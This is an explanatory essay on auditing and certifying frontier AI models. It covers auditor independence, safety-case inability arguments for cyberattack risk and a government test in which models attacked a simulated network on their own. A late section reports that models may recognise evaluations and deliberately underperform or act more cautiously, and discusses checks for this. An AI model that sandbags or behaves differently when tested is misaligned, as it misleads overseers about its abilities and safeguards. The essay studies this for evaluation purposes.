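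Random assignment also needs enough auditors. If only four firms have the expertise and two of them recently worked for the developer, the draw is between the other two. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, and might give it as little as the law allows. At present, developers grant access mostly out of goodwill, and an auditor they trust may learn more than one they resent. Legal rights of access would reduce this disadvantage of random assignment, and the Gujarat case shows what can go wrong when the client is comfortable with the auditor.

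A clearinghouse could hire auditors with money from a common fund, to which developers would pay fees based on their size. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude those with conflicts of interest and assign one to each developer. It could also pay a second team to recheck a sample of findings. A developer could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not pick a replacement.

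The clearinghouse would itself need to be independent. If developers controlled its board, the original problem would remain, with an extra layer of administration. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

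Illinois could test some of this cheaply. The state already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the emergency management agency pay the auditors. Even if developers still chose their auditors, rechecking a few audit reports each year would give auditors a reason to care about the judgment of someone other than the client.

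### After the audit

Yearly audits are infrequent for companies that may release several models a year. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a public report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But developers write both documents themselves, and they decide under their own frameworks whether a modification is substantial. An auditor may not review that decision until months after the release.

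Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to their findings, and that a finding lapse when one of its conditions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings for changes.

In the example of the virus test, the auditor could write that the finding holds only for the model tested and only while customers cannot retrain it on their own biological data. If the developer began allowing such retraining in June, the drug company would know that the finding no longer applied, without waiting for the next report. The Illinois law allows auditors to write such conditions but doesn't require it.

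## Whether a general-purpose model can be certified as safe

A bank's loan adviser, a school's grading system and a furniture shop's refund agent may all run on the same language model. If someone could certify that model as safe for any use, all three organisations would have much less to check. An audit of the developer does not establish this, because the auditor sees little of what customers do with the model. Some safety engineers think nobody could honestly issue such a certificate, since harm depends on use. One reply is that a model too weak to do something dangerous is too weak in every context, so an assessor could at least certify a limit on its abilities. Cyberattacks are a good test of this reply, because researchers have published the argument in full and the events of 2026 show how quickly such a certificate can go out of date.

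### Khlaaf's argument

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against assessing a general-purpose model as a whole. Her argument has four steps:

1. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or property. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and both depend on where the system operates and who uses it.
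2. To make this manageable, engineers define the conditions in which a system should work, such as the operational design domain of a driverless car. A general-purpose model has no such domain.
3. Without one, the possible applications are so numerous that nobody can list all the risks, let alone rate them.
4. An assessor should therefore choose one application, define its conditions and assess the risks there, then start again for the next application.

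A certifier who knows only a model's error rate cannot tell whether the model is safe, because the harm from an error depends on where the model is used. Suppose a model mistranslates one sentence in 500. A mistake on a restaurant menu might amuse a tourist, but a mistake in an asylum interview might contradict the applicant's earlier account and lose them their case.

Khlaaf also explains why some familiar shortcuts for judging safety do not work. Valves wear out at random but at measurable rates, so engineers can predict how many in a factory will fail. Software fails because of flaws in its design, so engineers can't learn much from failure rates for parts. Careful design also gives less confidence in a machine-learning model than in ordinary software, because it determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Even a system that does exactly what its makers intended can be unsafe.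 For example, a driverless car might move into the correct lane for a turn and force another driver to brake hard.

She points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. The comparison mostly supports her, but regulators also certify engines separately, and one type of engine can power several types of aircraft. This works because an engine has stated limits, such as its maximum thrust, and the aircraft's maker still has to show that the engine works safely once installed. Regulators can therefore certify a component if someone can state its limits.

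Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion about misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused every such request would also have to refuse to write ordinary office emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

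These arguments are convincing against certifying a model as safe for every use, but weaker against narrower claims, because some facts about a model hold across its uses. For example, a model that has never learned any Welsh cannot produce a convincing but subtly wrong translation of a Welsh asylum interview in any deployment.

Khlaaf's alternative is also incomplete, because she leaves the method for estimating a hazard's likelihood to later research. She asks assessors to examine an application's users, the people it affects, its technical weak points and the assets at stake. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in patients with darker skin. Her template rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. Without a method for estimating that frequency, even an assessment of a single use may rest partly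 on guesswork.

### Certifying every application

A regulator could accept Khlaaf's conclusion and require a certificate for every application. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, supports the principle. It ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task, environment and body of evidence, and warns that parts that work well alone can fail together if their assumptions conflict. For example, a robot arm may precisely follow a language model's sensible instructions and still crush a wine glass, because the instructions rely on the arm sensing how hard it grips and it has no sensor for that.

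Lupo and colleagues argue that there are too few auditors, too little time and too little accessible evidence to review every AI agent separately. A rough calculation supports them. If businesses ran 100,000 applications on one model, and three people needed four weeks to assess each, the work would occupy all of Britain's roughly 12,500 AI assurance workers for two years. Many of the applications would change before anyone assessed them.

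Regulators can reduce the work of certifying applications by concentrating on uses where mistakes matter most, as the EU AI Act does. Assessors can also reuse evidence, for example when 50 schools grade the same exam with the same software. Certifying applications this way is probably the best protection against mistakes in honest use.

Assessing individual applications does much less about deliberate misuse, because neither a criminal who uses a chat assistant to break into a hospital's network nor someone who has stolen the model's weights will submit their use for assessment.

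### Certifying the safeguards

Developers try to stop misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. All customers of a hosted model use it through the developer's service, so one assessment of these safeguards could cover every customer.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts that it considers higher risk.

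This is a large improvement, but as with the attack tests for AIUC-1, a persistent attacker can still get through when the failure rate is low. Account monitoring can catch some people who keep trying, so an assessor would need to test the whole arrangement, including how soon OpenAI notices a suspicious account and what it does next.

The purpose of a request is also hard to judge, as with the phishing email. A company's security staff and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) describes British officials' use of frontier models to scan the government's own public code for weaknesses. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also have blocked the officials' requests.

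A certificate for safeguards would describe a hosted service on a particular date. It would be worth having, particularly if someone other than the developer wrote the tests. But it would not apply to stolen or openly released weights, because whoever runs those copies can leave the safeguards out. It would also not protect against mistakes in ordinary use, such as giving a pupil's essay the wrong grade.

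### Certifying an upper limit on ability

Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the argument that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task even without safeguards. It offers a way around the third step of Khlaaf's argument, because the assessor has to examine one ability instead of listing every application in which the model might carry out the task.

Claiming that a general-purpose model is safe is ambitious for a safety case, which traditionally covers "a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a model in widespread use, where many people can ask it almost anything, so the operating environment is more or less the whole world. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would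 be sound.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a detailed safety case for cyberattack risk. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The template concerns a hypothetical model, so it contains no test results. The steps below follow the template and use invented scores to illustrate it.

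1. **State the claim.** The model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer divides this into a claim about known kinds of attack and another about novel kinds.
2. **Choose the risks to test.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare, who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and tries to exploit them. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
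3. **Choose proxy tasks.** Nobody can let a model attack a real power grid, so evaluators use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
4. **Set a threshold.** Evaluators measure how well people do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 20 of 100 exercises and apprentices solve 45. The score with the model must stay below 45.
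5. **Draw out the model's full ability.** Evaluators improve their instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it work through long tasks in stages and train it further on relevant examples. They continue until these efforts bring little more improvement.
6. **Compare the results.** Suppose non-experts who simply chat with the model solve 24 exercises. After all the work in step 5, the score rises to 38. The claim survives, but the margin is 7 points, not the 21 that a quick test would have suggested.

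How much the final score means often depends on the effort in step 5, which researchers call elicitation. A model that performs badly with poor instructions may do much better for an attacker who spends a month improving them. How hard evaluators should try depends on the expected attacker, since a government's hackers will put in far more work than an opportunistic criminal.

No one can write exercises for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the template relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if necessary. This part of the safety case is a promise about how the company will behave rather than a claim about what the model cannot do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a model from the market.

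### The premises that can fail

Each step depends on premises that could be false, and the template identifies many of them.

| Premise | How it can fail | Protection suggested in the template |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right risks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity agencies |
| The exercises predict real attacks | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly, or separate scores miss what its skills can do together | Outside review of the tasks |
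| The human scores are realistic | Volunteers are less motivated than real attackers | Experiments, supplemented by expert opinion |
| Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better training data, or keep better techniques to themselves | A threshold well below the dangerous level |
| The model did its best | It deliberately performs below its ability | Further training on worked examples, and checks for sudden jumps between models |

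The template also assumes that a model unable to help with the easiest dangerous tasks is unlikely to cause much concern elsewhere. This is reasonable for people, who normally learn easy things first, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, gives some reason to doubt it for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the challenges labelled easy, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither model solved any in the "elite" class, so the labels do reflect difficulty at the top of the scale. But an assessor who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on the easy challenges and assumed it would do worse on the hard ones would have been wrong.

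Doubts about the premises can add up. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions attach probabilities. If a case rests on ten independent premises and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A figure that low would be alarming in an aircraft's safety case, although the conclusion can still be true when a premise is false.

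Some of Khlaaf's objection also still applies. The developer no longer has to list every use of the model, but it still has to list attackers, methods, targets and ways a test could mislead. In several places, the template assumes that such a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues say the resulting uncertainty may be the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

The finished claim that a model cannot do something also depends on the setting, although a limit on ability is supposed to hold everywhere. It holds only for a model with certain tools, an attacker with a certain budget and a target with certain defences. These are conditions of use, though fewer than in an ordinary safety case.

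### How the claim expires

An inability claim expires when the developer releases a new version of the model. It can expire sooner if somebody builds better tools for the model, the developer lets customers train it on their own data, or the targets become easier to attack. A developer that has released the weights can't recall them if this happens, so Goemans and colleagues want its safety case to account for developments further in the future.

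AI is progressing too quickly for long-lasting certificates to be realistic. The AI Security Institute measures a model's "time horizon" in cybersecurity, the length of task it can complete without help, by how long the task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too.

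Suppose a developer considers tasks of length *L* dangerous and its current model can manage tasks of length *C*. If the horizon of its successive models doubles every *d* months, they will reach the limit after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*C*) months.

If the current model can manage a quarter of the dangerous length, the limit is two doublings away, which is 16 months at the first rate and a little over nine at the second. If a company renewed its certificate once a year and let it cover whichever model was current, renewal would come before the limit at the first rate, but at the second the model would pass the limit before renewal.

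A developer can also invalidate the claim by accident. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and working independently. An update meant to help a model build websites could therefore also improve its ability to attack them. The developer would need to repeat the cyber tests after any substantial improvement, whatever its purpose.

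OpenAI has withdrawn a claim of this kind. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", the level below "Critical" in its framework. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI was right to withdraw its inability claim once the evidence stopped supporting it, without waiting for someone to prove the opposite.

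### The Zero Energy test

Tests in Britain soon provided that proof, at least for a simulated target. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to the institute, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

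The institute then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices and, unlike earlier ones, has no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds further details.

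| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate on this network was above 78 per cent. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median costs were well below the $1,000 budget that Goemans and colleagues gave their data analyst. In 2024 they mainly considered how a model might help a human attacker, and called threats from models acting alone speculative.

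The conditions of the test limit what anyone can conclude from it:

- **The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards.** The results show what the models can do, and would be relevant if somebody stole the weights. They do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.
- **No security team was defending the network.** A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out. The test cannot show how often this would happen.
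- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** An attacker outside a real company might have to obtain that access first, so the test may make the whole attack look easier than it is.
- **The network was a simulation.** Real networks may be more complicated or less well protected.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the results don't show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. But the results do rule out certifying either Astra model as safe to release on the grounds that it can't break into a hardened company network. OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards instead, and this test did not examine them.

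The institute considers the results to support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. That seems fair, though one simulated network, Zero Energy, cannot settle the matter alone. Another way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which this test did not include. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) already describes the progress of frontier models as changing every organisation's calculation of risk.

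A model's failure is more informative when the test conditions are easy. If a model cannot break in with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, it would probably do no better in a harder setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore useful evidence of what it cannot do, provided that the evaluators drew out its full ability.

It still takes many failed runs to show that a model cannot do a task, though a single success shows that it can. Ten failed runs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate was below about 26 per cent, and a real attacker may need to succeed just once. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, a developer would need about 3,000 failed runs to show that the rate was below one in 1,000. If each run cost $168, the total would be about $500,000, which a large developer could afford but few independent researchers could.

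The test is also losing its value. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the newest models break into a network every time, evaluators can compare how dangerous they are only by how quickly and cheaply they do it. The network can still help certify the limits of weaker models. For stronger ones, evaluators will have to keep building harder networks, which is slow if each takes five months.

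### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Every certificate based on tests assumes that the model will behave similarly in use. Models sometimes do worse in use because tests are tidier than real work. *When AI Leaves the Lab* warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real weaknesses. Tests can also make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is, which is more worrying for a safety certificate.

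One possible cause is that the model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on AUC, the measure researchers used for the sepsis alarm, while people scored 0.92. These models are now old, and Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that frontier systems are getting better at detecting tests and adjusting their behaviour. They add that METR no longer considers testing a model's abilities before release sufficient by itself.

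A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, just as a student may try hard on a mock exam they know doesn't count. If the model does change its behaviour, the effect depends on what the assessor wants to certify. Refusing dangerous requests more often during a test makes the model's safeguards look stronger than they are, while trying less hard makes its abilities look more limited.

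The way an evaluator describes a task could also affect the result. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 500 hacking exercises twice, described once as practice for a company's security staff and once as a test of dangerous abilities. The model solves 300 under the first description and 200 under the second, without indicating that it tried less hard. An evaluator who used only the second description would underestimate the model's ability by a third.

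Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming for strategic reasons. A developer using their template today would need evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

Evaluators could collect some of that evidence by giving a model the same tasks under several descriptions and comparing the scores. They could also train it further on successful examples, as the template suggests, and see whether its score rises sharply. After release, the developer could check whether customers are getting the model to do things it failed to do in the tests. None of these checks is conclusive, but a claim that passed all of them would be considerably stronger than one based on a single set of scores.

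Underperformance can explain why a model failed to break into a network, but not why it succeeded. The two Astra models' successes on Zero Energy are therefore still good evidence of what they can do, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can't. A certifier could still record those failures in a narrow certificate, along with the model's version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the date. The certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model or its tools, or lets customers train the model on their own data. A security team could use the certificate to judge how much damage a stolen copy of the model might do, but a school that wanted to grade essays with the same model would still have to test it on essays.
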